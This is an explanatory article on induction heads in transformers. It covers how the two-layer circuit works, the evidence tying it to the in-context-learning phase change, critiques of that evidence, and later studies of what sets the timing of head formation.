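# Induction heads, in-context learning and the training phase change

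## What is an induction head, and how does it work?

An induction head is a component of a transformer language model that continues repeated patterns. If A appears in a text immediately followed by B, and A later appears again, the head raises the probability that B comes next. The usual shorthand is [A][B] … [A] → [B]. The rule holds for any A and B, including surnames, variable names in code, and gibberish strings that never appear in the training data.

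Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found and named these heads. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out the mechanism in very small models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Largely the same group (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed up with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, where they defined the heads in a way that applies to models of any size and argued that they might drive most of what a transformer learns from its context.

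### Some vocabulary

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in the models of the 2021 paper). At every position in a text, it outputs a number, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry that could come next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. The loss on a token is 0.69 nats if that probability was one half, and 4.6 nats if it was one in a hundred.

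Each token position has a vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers, and every layer reads from it and adds something back. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers apply a nonlinear function to each position separately. Attention layers consist of several heads that run in parallel and are the only parts of the model that move information between positions. After the last layer, a matrix converts each vector into logits. To measure what a component contributes, researchers ablate it, meaning they delete its output or replace it with an average, and measure how the model's performance changes.

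An attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position, namely a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j gives an attention score, and a softmax over all positions up to i turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one. The head then adds up the values according to those weights and writes the result into position i. Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrices together, which leaves two:

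`score(i, j) = x_i^T W_QK x_j`

`output(i) = sum over j of A(i, j) · W_OV x_j`

Here x_i is the residual stream vector at position i, and A(i, j) is the attention weight from i to j. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit what it writes once it attends there. The two circuits use separate weights, so one can study either while holding the other fixed.

"In-context learning" means a model's use of earlier text in its input to predict better, with no change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues point out that the literature measures it in two different ways. One is few-shot accuracy, used in the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3. Researchers give the model a few worked examples of a task, such as translation or addition, and count how often it gets the next one right. The other is loss by position, used in the 2020 work of Jared Kaplan and colleagues on scaling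 laws. It measures how far the loss, averaged over many texts, falls as the context gets longer. Olsson and colleagues chose loss by position because it does not depend on anyone's choice of tasks, but they concede that it combines every use of context into one number. Much of the later disagreement about induction heads arises because researchers used different measures.

### The two-layer circuit

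The 2021 paper studies transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers. This drastic simplification makes the models easier to analyse algebraically. With the attention weights held fixed, the rest of such a model is linear (up to a normalisation step), so one can expand it into a sum of separate paths from input tokens to output logits and read each path from the weights.

With one attention layer, the paths amount to lookup tables. Each head stores associations of the form "if A occurred earlier and the current token is B, raise C", which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. By the paper's measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly copied, meaning they raised the probability of the token they attended to in places where it would plausibly fit. Separate circuits determine where a head attends and which token it promotes, so a head that raises both "keep … in mind"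 and "keep … at bay" must also raise the erroneous "keep … in bay". Some one-layer heads come close to induction when the tokenizer stores a word as one token with a leading space but splits it without the space. For example, " Ralph" is one token, but "Ralph" becomes "R" and "alph". The head attends from "R" back to " Ralph" and promotes "alph", but only because its weights already store that pair.

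A model with two layers can do something more general. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and writes the previous token's identity into the current position. Position j then holds both its own token and a record of token j−1.

The induction head is in the second layer. Its keys use the output of the previous-token head, an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues call K-composition, and its query comes from the current token. At each position j, the head therefore compares the current token with the token before j. Where they match, position j immediately follows an earlier occurrence of the current token, and the head attends to it. The OV circuit then copies the token at j by raising that token's logit.

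In symbols, suppose the previous-token head attends perfectly, so that it adds W_OV^prev x_(j−1) to position j. Take the query from the current token alone. The induction head's score then splits in two:

`score(i, j) = x_i^T W_QK x_j + x_i^T W_QK W_OV^prev x_(j−1)`

The added right-hand term compares the token at i with the token at j−1. If the combined matrix maps each token's embedding back onto itself, the term is large when the two tokens match. To keep the comparison accurate, the record of token j−1 must stay separate from token j's own embedding. The residual stream has room for both because it has hundreds of dimensions, even in small models, and a head writes to only a small subspace of them.

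In this example, the model has just read the second "blue" in the text "blue cat sat blue", at position 4. We assume that the previous-token head writes nothing at position 1, which has no predecessor. We also assume that a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Position | Token | Previous token on record | Score from position 4 | Attention weight |
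|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | cat | blue | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | sat | cat | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | blue | sat | 0 | 0.007 |

The exponential of 5 is 148.4 and the exponential of 0 is 1, so "cat" receives 148.4/151.4 of the attention, about 0.98. If the OV circuit adds 4 to the logit of a token that gets full attention, "cat" gains about 3.9 and "sat" gains 0.03, which multiplies the odds of "cat" against "sat" by about 49. In a longer text with 499 other tokens that score 0, a score of 5 gives "cat" only 0.23 of the attention, and it takes a score of 10 to get back to 0.98. A working induction head therefore needs a match score much higher than the other scores. When there is no match, the heads that Elhage and colleagues examined attend to a special token at the start of the text and contribute almost nothing.

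Real text often has more than one earlier match. If "blue" had come before "cat" in one place and "dog" in another, and both matches scored equally, the head would split its attention evenly between "cat" and "dog". Theorists who want to define the task exactly have to decide how to handle such cases. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer constructions, notes that the task has several variants, each with a slightly different solution.

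### Why one layer is not enough

A standard head in the first layer computes its attention score from x_i, x_j and their positions. The score does not depend on token j−1, so the head cannot favor "cat" for coming after "blue". It could attend to the first "blue" instead, but its OV circuit would then receive information only about "blue", not about the token that followed it.

That argument covers only the obvious approach. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a size requirement for any one-layer transformer that solves the version of the task in which the model must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. With h heads, embedding dimension m and p bits of precision, a one-layer transformer can solve this task on inputs of length n only if the product hmp grows at least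 in proportion to n. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a constant number of heads, a constant embedding dimension and about log n bits of precision, which makes hmp exponentially smaller.

The proof uses the transformer to send information from Alice to Bob. Alice holds a string of k bits, and Bob holds an index and wants the bit at that position. They build a sequence that alternates Alice's bits with filler symbols from Bob. Bob's symbols are all zeros except for a question mark directly before the bit he wants, and the sequence ends with another question mark. A model that does induction must then output the bit Bob wants. In a one-layer model, Alice's tokens contribute only a weighted average of values and a normalising constant to each head, and she can send those to Bob in roughly mp bits per head. But Alice must send at least k bits in total for Bob to be able to recover an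 arbitrary bit. So hmp must be at least of order k, which is about half the length of the input.

The theorem rules out a compact, general one-layer solution to induction, and that limit matters for contexts of thousands of tokens. A wide enough single layer could still perform induction on short inputs.

### How well the account holds up

Elhage and colleagues first tested their account on a sequence of tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, which they repeated three times. Ordinary statistics about which words follow which are useless on such input, yet the induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one. This is their most convincing check, because a head that merely attended to plausible next words would have failed it.

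The researchers also checked the weights directly, using eigenvalues. If a matrix maps some combination of tokens to a positive multiple of itself, those tokens, taken together, raise their own scores, which is roughly what copying or matching requires. A random matrix should have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. For the induction heads, the eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive in both the OV circuit and the part of the QK circuit that runs through the previous-token head, as the theory requires. This test may seem slightly circular, because the researchers had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition. They reply that strong composition implies nothing about sign, which seems right. They also acknowledge that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some individual tokens.

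Elhage and colleagues also tested V-composition, which this account leaves out. In V-composition, heads chain their OV circuits, so that a second-layer head moves information that a first-layer head has already moved. To measure all such chains at once, they recorded every attention pattern, froze them, and re-ran the model with chains above a given length removed. The chains made little difference to the loss in this two-layer model. This result isn't evidence against K-composition, which acts on the attention patterns that the test holds fixed.

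The paper's original diagram of which heads compose with which appeared to show a single first-layer head feeding the induction heads and no other notable composition. After publication, the team found a bug in its linear algebra library. The code reordered a matrix product in a way that preserves the eigenvalues but changes the norm, which the diagram was supposed to show. In the corrected version, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens.

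Redwood Research, an AI safety group, replicated the finding in two-layer attention-only models, as Adam Scherlis reported in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published alongside their paper. Redwood replaced a head's attention scores with idealised ones and compared the increase in loss with the increase from ablating the head. For the first-layer head, perfect previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference, so the head's effect comes almost entirely from attending to the previous token. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to exact [A][B] … [A] matches, otherwise to the first token) recovered about 65%. Adding longer matches of the form [A][B][C] … [A][B] → [C] recovered a further 10%, which leaves roughly a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained by the extended rule.

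Redwood's more detailed write-up, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, is more critical of the simple account. Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about a circuit by replacing every input that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with the corresponding value from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should barely change. The model had two layers of eight heads, two of them induction heads, and the test used tokens after which induction tends to help. Feeding the induction heads an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and a hypothesis about how these heads work should explain that increase of 0.053.

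The textbook account of the circuit includes three claims about the induction heads, and Redwood tested each separately with causal scrubbing. Values built from the token embedding alone recovered 90% of the gap, keys built from the previous-token head alone recovered 79%, and queries built from the current token's embedding alone recovered only 51%. All three restrictions together recovered 35%. Much of the shortfall arises because several other first-layer heads attend mostly to copies of the current token and so alter its vector in a regular way, and the induction heads' weights have adapted to the altered version. Some of the rest comes from matching on more than one preceding token. Hypotheses that allow for both effects recovered between 86% and 91%.

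The 65% and 35% figures measure different things, because the scrubbing test restricts far more of the circuit at once and covers only selected tokens. Neither result overturns the basic two-head mechanism, but both suggest that the two-head diagram is an incomplete description of an induction head, even in a toy model.

### A different route in GPT-2

A different mechanism can produce the same behaviour. In GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism, in which the earlier head attends from the current token to previous occurrences of the same token and retrieves their position instead of their identity. The induction head's query uses this position, shifted forward by one, to attend to the token that came next. In "blue cat sat blue", the earlier head at position 4 attends to the first "blue" and retrieves its position, 1.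 The induction head shifts this to 2 and attends to "cat". This is called Q-composition because the earlier head's output feeds into the induction head's query.

A single matrix can perform this shift when position embeddings follow sine waves, as they often do, because moving along a set of sine waves by a fixed step is a rotation. The mechanism also requires position information in the residual stream, where a head can read it and copy it to another position. GPT-2 adds position information there, but Anthropic's small models add it only when a head computes queries and keys, so they can't use this mechanism.

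### A definition by behaviour

MLP layers are a stronger reason than GPT-2 not to define induction heads by their wiring. They make up about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, and their nonlinearity prevents the expansion into separate paths that made the small models interpretable. In a model with MLP layers, a head's query may depend on features that several earlier layers computed together, and nobody had a workable way to determine this from the weights. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

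For the prefix-matching score they draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, repeat the sequence four times, and put a start token in front. With t_i for the token at position i, the score is

`prefix matching = average of A(i, j) over all pairs with j ≤ i and t_(j−1) = t_i`

and they average the result over ten such sequences. (The paper's wording wavers between the earlier copy and the token after it. The token after it is the one that fits the paper's own account of the mechanism.) The copying score uses 25 random tokens as well. It takes the head's direct effect on the logits, keeps only the increases above the mean, and computes what share of them goes to the attended token, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

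In small attention-only models, where both kinds of test are possible, these scores correlate well with the eigenvalue measures, so the behavioural test seems to identify the same heads. The scores form a continuum, with no sharp line between passing and failing. The group of high-scoring heads is clear in small models but less distinct in large ones.

The test also takes little compute and requires no theory of the model under study. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the criterion to the publicly available GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models and found likely induction heads, mostly from the middle layers onward. When he gave the largest GPT-2 the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel twice, one head attended from virtually every token in the second copy to the token after its counterpart in the first.

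A high score shows only that a head does literal copying. Olsson and colleagues suspected that the same heads also perform looser matching, such as between a word and its translation, but that needs separate evidence. A head with a low score can still be active when the prompt contains worked examples, as later research showed with "function vector" heads, whose output encodes the task those examples demonstrate.

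## What evidence tied induction heads to the phase change?

The central claim of Olsson and colleagues' 2022 paper is that induction heads may perform most of the in-context learning in large transformers. They counted heads that match similar tokens as induction heads, along with those that match identical ones. They defined in-context learning by the loss at different token positions, not by few-shot accuracy. They gave six arguments, which vary widely in strength, and described their evidence as "preliminary and indirect".

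The researchers studied 34 models and trained each once. The small models have one to six layers, with or without MLP layers, and the team trained a second set of these on books alone to see whether the dataset mattered. Six "full-scale" models range from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. The remaining few were used to test a modified architecture. The team saved snapshots throughout training and scored the attention heads in each snapshot. In the small models, they also ablated heads one at a time, performing more than 50,000 ablations.

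### The in-context learning score

To track in-context learning with a single number, they compared the average loss at two positions, using 10,000 texts of 512 tokens each:

`in-context learning score = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500`

By token 50 the language and type of document are usually clear, and token 500 is close to the end of the context. Olsson and colleagues admit that the choice of these two positions is somewhat arbitrary. Their formal definition makes the score more negative as in-context learning increases, but their main argument treats the score as positive. Some later papers keep the negative version and report a "drop" in the score when in-context learning improves.

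Loss is a negative log probability, so an average loss corresponds to the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the correct tokens. A score of 0.4 nats means that this geometric mean is e^0.4, or about 1.5, times as high at token 500 as at token 50, while a score of 0.15 nats means it is only 1.16 times as high.

### What happens in the phase change

Early in training, the loss largely stops improving after about the 50th token in the context, and the in-context learning score is below 0.15 nats. This score then rises quickly to about 0.4 nats and stays there for the rest of training. Some heads' prefix-matching scores rise sharply in the same window. One-layer models never form induction heads, and their in-context learning score never rises much.

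In their main text, Olsson and colleagues place the phase change at 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, which is perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for a large model. Their methods section gives 1 to 3 billion tokens for the small models, and they don't reconcile the two ranges. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) shows that the token count changes with batch size and context size. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived a formation time for a simplified transformer that grows with the square of the context length.

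The training loss curve has a visible bump during the phase change, where the loss briefly falls more steeply than it did just before. This is the only part of the curve that isn't convex. The loss is an average over so many tokens that learning a skill like arithmetic would barely affect it, so a visible bump suggests that a large share of the model's predictions changed.

To see which predictions changed, the team recorded the loss on the same 10,000 tokens at every snapshot. They treated each list of losses as a point in a 10,000-dimensional space and plotted the two directions in which the points varied most. Each multi-layer model's path through this plot turns sharply during the phase change, so from then on training improves a different mix of predictions.

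In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, "The Dursleys" takes up four tokens and appears several times. During the phase change, the model gets much better at predicting the last of these tokens, "leys", but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter". "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times before, so the model now predicts it again. This error is more informative than the improvement because many kinds of change could help with "leys", but a head that copies whatever followed the same token last time should make exactly this mistake. This is only one passage, and Olsson and colleagues present it as an anecdote.

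### Does co-occurrence show causation?

Their opening argument is that two such sharp changes are very unlikely to coincide by chance in so many models. They add that over 75% of the final in-context learning score forms in the window, which one might naively take as the induction heads' share. (That figure requires a starting score below 0.1 nats, since a rise from 0.15 to 0.4 is only 63% of the total.)

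The timing is well measured in the small models, which have 200 snapshots each, about 50 million tokens apart. The full-scale models have only 14 or 15 each, and the number of training steps doubles from one snapshot to the next. For the four smallest, consecutive snapshots fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one is within the phase change window of 2.5 to 5 billion. Changes a billion tokens apart could easily look simultaneous at that spacing.

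More snapshots would not rule out a shared cause for induction heads and better in-context learning. The model may learn at this point to compose layers in general, which would allow induction heads to form along with other mechanisms that need several heads. In-context learning would then improve as induction heads appeared, even if they caused only part of the improvement. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) examines one small language model more closely. Its previous-token heads begin to develop at about step 6,500, while prefix matching and in-context learning improve together from about step 8,500. This order is consistent with the two-head circuit, but also with the model gaining a general ability to compose layers at about step 8,500.

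The training schedule is another possible confound. Olsson and colleagues state in the main text that the window doesn't appear to match any scheduled change, but they report in the methods section that the learning rate ramps up over the first 1.5 billion tokens. That overlaps with the window of 1 to 3 billion tokens in the small models. The ramp can't be the whole explanation, because the one-layer models had the same schedule and no phase change.

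### Smeared keys

A better test is to change when induction heads can form and see whether in-context learning moves with them. An ordinary one-layer model can't form them because a head's key at position j contains no information about token j−1. The team removed this obstacle by mixing each key with the one before it:

`new k_j = σ(α) · k_j + (1 − σ(α)) · k_(j−1)`

Each head learns its own parameter α, which the function σ converts to a number between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is close to 0, the key at position j represents the previous token. The value at position j still represents token j, so a single head, without a previous-token head, can match the earlier token and copy the one after it.

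If induction heads cause the jump, one-layer models with smeared keys should have a phase change, and deeper ones might have theirs earlier. If induction heads are only one of several major causes, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time. The one-layer model developed in-context learning, and the two-layer model developed it earlier than the same model without smeared keys.

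Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that ablating a head in a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that point in training, whereas the smeared-key experiment intervenes on the circuit's formation.

The smeared-key experiment has two weaknesses. First, the main text reports earlier in-context learning for "two-layer and larger models", but the methods section covers only smeared-key models with one and two layers. Second, the modification gives every head access to the previous token, which could help the model use context in ways other than induction. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and that larger models may have other mechanisms.

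In *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested a method similar to smeared keys at a much larger scale. Their method mixes values as well as keys with those of the previous position. A single layer using it learned a synthetic induction task perfectly, and faster than two standard layers did. They also trained models with 2.9 billion and 19 billion parameters, and both had higher average scores across eight benchmarks than the standard architecture (38.6 against 36.5 for the smaller size, 38.8 against 38.1 for the larger).

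These results suggest that easier induction is useful in large models too, but they add little to the 2022 argument. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether a phase change moved. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, their 2.9-billion-parameter model gained 3.6 points with five worked examples in the prompt and 4.0 points with none, so the benefit wasn't specific to learning from examples.

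### Ablation in small models

Olsson and colleagues consider ablation their strongest evidence. They ran each model once and saved all its attention patterns. Then they ran it again with one head's output set to zero and forced every other head to reuse its saved pattern. This isolates the head's direct contribution. A previous-token head's main effect is on where induction heads attend, and the frozen patterns preserve that effect.

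From the start of the phase change to the end of training, induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning score in small attention-only models. Removing an induction head also shifted the losses on individual tokens in roughly the opposite direction to the phase change.

Removing most other heads increased the score, probably because a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge of language or context. If an ablation damages the general knowledge, context can improve the model's predictions more. A worse model can therefore have a higher score, so the score is not a reliable measure of ability.

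Ablation is harder to interpret in models with MLP layers, where the heads' contributions don't simply add up. Removing a head that had no meaningful role might still shift the inputs to an MLP layer and disrupt its neurons, which would exaggerate the head's importance. Or an MLP layer might rely on two heads but work with either one, so removing one at a time would hide the importance of both. The team therefore calls the ablations in these models "only suggestive".

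*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports ablations in small open models, scored on a synthetic copying task. In Pythia-70M, removing the top induction head had an effect of 1.41 on the score, and removing the whole MLP block in the same layer had an effect of 2.16. The comparison is uneven because an MLP block is much larger than a head, but it does show that even copying depends on more than attention.

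The small models also had a few exceptions. In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that was not an induction head appeared late in training, and removing it had much the same effect as reversing the phase change. In the six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one particular induction head moved the score opposite to the expected direction. Olsson and colleagues list both as unexplained.

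They did no ablations on the full-scale models because the compute required grows faster than model size. Bigger models have more heads, and each ablation takes longer. Other researchers later ran ablations on larger models and tended to find that removing induction heads hurts the in-context learning score more, while removing function vector heads hurts few-shot accuracy more. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also reports this pattern.

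### Heads that translate and match categories

Literal copying can't account for most of what large models do with context, so induction heads must do something more flexible if the thesis is right. Olsson and colleagues looked for examples in their 13-billion-parameter model and found a head in layer 7 that scored 0.85 for prefix matching on random tokens. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, it attended from each word to roughly the word that should come next in an earlier version, even where the word order differed. Its copying score was only 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1. The team guessed that later layers need to process its output further.

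They tested another head on made-up lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a color and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head mostly attended to earlier lines of the same type. For "January bird", it attended more to "April fish" than to "grey bird", even though "grey bird" shares a word with it. About 65% of the head's attention went to correct positions. With four equally common types, attention spread evenly over the earlier lines would put about 25% there, so the head was clearly sensitive to the categories but far from reliable.

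These heads also copy random sequences, so they meet the formal definition of an induction head. Literal copying may be a special case of looser matching, just as repeating an English sentence is a trivial translation from English to English. Or a head may copy literally when it reads raw tokens and match more abstractly when it reads features computed by earlier layers. The team picked the examples by hand, so the examples show that some induction heads can match loosely, but not how many do or how much of the score depends on it.

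### From small models to large ones

The fifth argument is based on how induction heads work. A head that looks up earlier occurrences of the current token and copies what followed has more to draw on as the text gets longer, so it should reduce the loss at later positions. This is strong reason to think that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in models of any size, but it doesn't show how much. For two-layer attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues go further and argue by elimination. The only other candidates they see are simple copying heads, which one-layer models also have without showing the jump in in-context learning.

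That elimination depends on an accurate description of the small models. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both Anthropic papers, said on the podcast AXRP in 2023 that the 2021 paper's simple picture of composition in such models was "probably just wrong", citing Redwood's causal scrubbing. The heads may still drive in-context learning in these models, but through a more complicated mechanism than the argument assumes.

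The last argument extrapolates from small models to large ones. Both have the same jump in the in-context learning score, similar bends in their training paths, and induction heads that appear at about the same time. The team argues that if the mechanism changed with size, the measurements should show some sign of it. Their own appendix contains a few signs. Induction heads form in the last layer of small attention-only models but mostly in the first half of the 24-layer and 40-layer models. Models with more than 16 layers also contain some heads that match prefixes and then *lower* the logit of the token they attend to. These differences don't refute the extrapolation, but they make the alternative that the team takes most seriously more plausible. In that alternative, larger models have room for other kinds of composition, which form in the same window and together contribute more to in-context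 learning than the induction heads do.

Olsson and colleagues summarise their case by giving the strongest evidence they have for each claim:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do the majority of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

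"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" generously rates as "medium" the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. For that claim, the paper treats the smeared-key experiment as weak evidence, the heads' flexibility as a matter of plausibility, and the extrapolation from small models as an analogy. It has no ablations of large models and doesn't count the mechanism as evidence that the heads account for most of their in-context learning. The rating therefore depends entirely on induction heads and in-context learning emerging together during training, and the paper has few training snapshots of large models to show this.

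### Why the score stays at 0.4 nats

After the phase change, the score is about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model, and it hardly changes with further training. Olsson and colleagues found this strange, since almost everything else about a model improves with size and training. To check whether their choice of positions was responsible, they measured from various starting points to the end of the 8,192-token context, and the differences between models remained small.

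Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but they gain most of this advantage within the first ten tokens, perhaps because they have learned more about the world and need less context. After that, both improve by a similar amount. The score is the difference between two losses, so any advantage already present at token 50 cancels out.

Suppose a small model's loss falls from 3.4 nats at token 50 to 3.0 at token 500, and a large model's falls from 2.4 to 2.0 (these numbers are invented). Both losses fall by 0.4 nats, so the models get the same in-context learning score. The geometric mean probability assigned to the correct next token rises from 3.3% to 5.0% in the small model and from 9.1% to 13.5% in the large one. The large model has already made the easy gains by token 50, so its last 0.4 nats probably require harder inferences from the text, and induction heads may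 not be enough for those.

The same applies to a single model over time. Its loss at token 50 keeps falling during training, so its loss at token 500 must fall by as much for the score to stay level. Other mechanisms could become responsible for much of the model's in-context learning without any visible change in the score. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge this and say their case for induction heads is stronger at the phase change than at the end of training. They have no explanation for why the model's growing ability to use context should so closely balance the growing difficulty of further improvement.

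## Why do induction heads form abruptly, and what sets the timing?

Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would lower the loss. In an induction circuit, each part's gradient depends on the other parts. Attending to the right token lowers the loss only if the head then copies that token, and the head can find the token only if an earlier head has recorded which token came before it. While every part is weak, improving any one of them hardly lowers the loss, so they all improve slowly. As they get stronger, they increase each other's gradients and learning speeds up.

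### A toy calculation

An invented example shows how sharp the result can be. Suppose a circuit has three parts with strengths a, b and c, and works only as well as their product:

`s = abc`

`loss = (1 − s)² / 2`

Gradient descent then increases a at the rate (1 − s)bc, and the same goes for b and c. If all three start at 0.1, they stay equal, and while s is small each grows at a rate of about its own square. That gives

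`a = b = c ≈ 1 / (10 − t)`

so s is 0.001 at t = 0, 0.008 at t = 5 and about 0.125 at t = 8. After that, the approximation fails because it leaves out the factor (1 − s). The full equation has s reaching 0.5 at about t = 9.1 and 0.9 at about t = 10. The loss falls by only 1.4% in the first half of that time, and about four fifths of the total fall comes in the last fifth.

A single part that didn't depend on others would learn fastest at the start. If a is already 1 when training begins, and b and c start at 0.1 as before, s reaches 0.5 at about t = 2.1 instead of 9.1. Most of the delay therefore comes from the parts depending on one another. The starting values matter too, since starting all three parts at 0.05 roughly doubles the delay.

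Networks without nonlinearities also multiply the weights of successive layers, and their learning curves can be solved exactly. Olsson and colleagues suggested that these solutions might help connect circuits to the theory of learning.

### Formation in synthetic tasks

Muşat and colleagues found a similar dependence in a two-layer transformer simplified enough to analyse mathematically. The model reads N item-label pairs, then sees one of the items again and must output its label. They proved that if all the weights start at zero and the data have certain symmetries, training can move the weights in only 19 directions, however large the model is. The distance moved in each direction is a "pseudo-parameter".

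Only three of the 19 end up large, and together they form an induction head. One controls attention to the previous token, another controls the matching, and the third controls the output. When the team held the other 16 at zero, the induction head formed slightly sooner.

When only these three can change, the output part always emerges first. Untrained attention spreads evenly over the context, so it retrieves a little of the correct label, which is enough for the output part to learn in time proportional to N. The matching part comes next. It learns from the faint trace of each item that the untrained first layer leaves at the item's label, so its gradient is about 1/N² and it takes time proportional to N². The first layer learns last, and quickly, because its gradient is strong by then. Total formation time grows with N², so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples it.

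The toy circuit could not start from zero, because every gradient would be zero. This transformer can, because even untrained attention retrieves something.

The order of emergence probably doesn't carry over to language. In this task, attention to the previous token develops last, but in the small language model described earlier, previous-token heads began to develop about 2,000 steps before prefix matching. This is probably because knowing the previous token helps to predict ordinary text even without induction, whereas in this task it is useless on its own.

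Earlier experiments had suggested that several parts interact. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on images with randomly assigned labels. The model was given two labelled images and had to label a third. To find out which parts delayed the others, the team fixed chosen activations throughout training, which they call clamping. They identified three subcircuits that develop smoothly but together produce a sudden change. One was copying, which researchers had often assumed was easy to learn. Any one of the eight second-layer heads could learn the task alone, but the phase change then came later.

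*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) trained models on sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before, with new probabilities for every sequence. The models first gave every symbol equal probability, then predicted symbols by how common they were in the current sequence, and finally switched rapidly to predicting them by how often they had followed the preceding symbol. The paper found evidence that the intermediate solution may delay the final one.

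In all these tasks, the model gets stuck on a partial solution that uses the context without matching anything. Singh and colleagues' model, for example, split its prediction about equally between the two labels it had just seen. The partial solution may lengthen the plateau because it already removes some of the loss that a full induction circuit would remove.

### Batch size, context size and repetition

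In natural text, longer contexts generally make induction heads form after fewer updates, where an update is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of text. That is the finding of *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, by Tatsuya Aoyama, Ethan Wilcox and Nathan Schneider. They trained models of 50 million to 350 million parameters on web text and added six public models from the Pythia family, the largest with 6.9 billion. For each model, they estimated when the best prefix-matching score began to rise. With B sequences per batch and C tokens per sequence, they found

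`updates ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)`

Doubling the context size cuts the number of updates before the rise begins by about 35%, and doubling the batch size cuts it by about 23%. But each update then covers twice as many tokens, so the rise begins 30% later in tokens for the longer context and 55% later for the larger batch. For batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it gives about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens. A window stated in tokens, like the one from 2022, therefore applies only to models with similar batch and context sizes.

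The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 80% of the models and tested it on the rest, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation. Model size made no detectable difference. However, all six Pythia models used the same batch and context sizes, so above 350 million parameters this result comes from only one combination of the two.

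The results from natural text and the synthetic task may be compatible. A longer context contains more wrong places to attend to, which slows learning in Muşat and colleagues' task. In natural text, a longer context also puts more tokens into each update and contains more repeated pairs of tokens. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that these benefits eventually level off and the extra difficulty outweighs them. They saw signs of later formation at their largest context sizes but are not sure of the cause.

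They also separated two properties of repetition. Frequency is how often a token reappears in the context, and reliability is how often it is then followed by the same token as before. They varied both properties in text generated from real word-pair statistics. Induction heads formed when frequency was 0.1 and reliability was 0.9, but not when the values were swapped, although both texts had the same number of repeated pairs. This makes sense, because a head that copies what came next last time is usually wrong if reliability is low.

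Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of natural-text passages with at least one repeated pair. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply, and at a share of 30% no induction heads formed. They conclude that repetition does not affect when the rise begins, but the evidence is weak because the correlation between the two was −0.64, and they had too few settings to distinguish it from chance.

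### Changing the training data

A sudden change could also come from the data, if a model happened to see especially useful text at the right moment. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) tested this in Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. It used influence functions to estimate how a particular head's performance at induction would change if one training sample counted slightly more.

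The most influential samples were highly repetitive, including LaTeX, XML, code, database rows and strings of gibberish. The top 10% accounted for up to half of the total influence. Removing high-influence samples, up to 10% of all samples, delayed the formation of induction heads, and duplicating them sped it up. Doing the same with random samples had little effect. The final scores were similar either way, so the influential samples mainly affected how quickly the heads formed.

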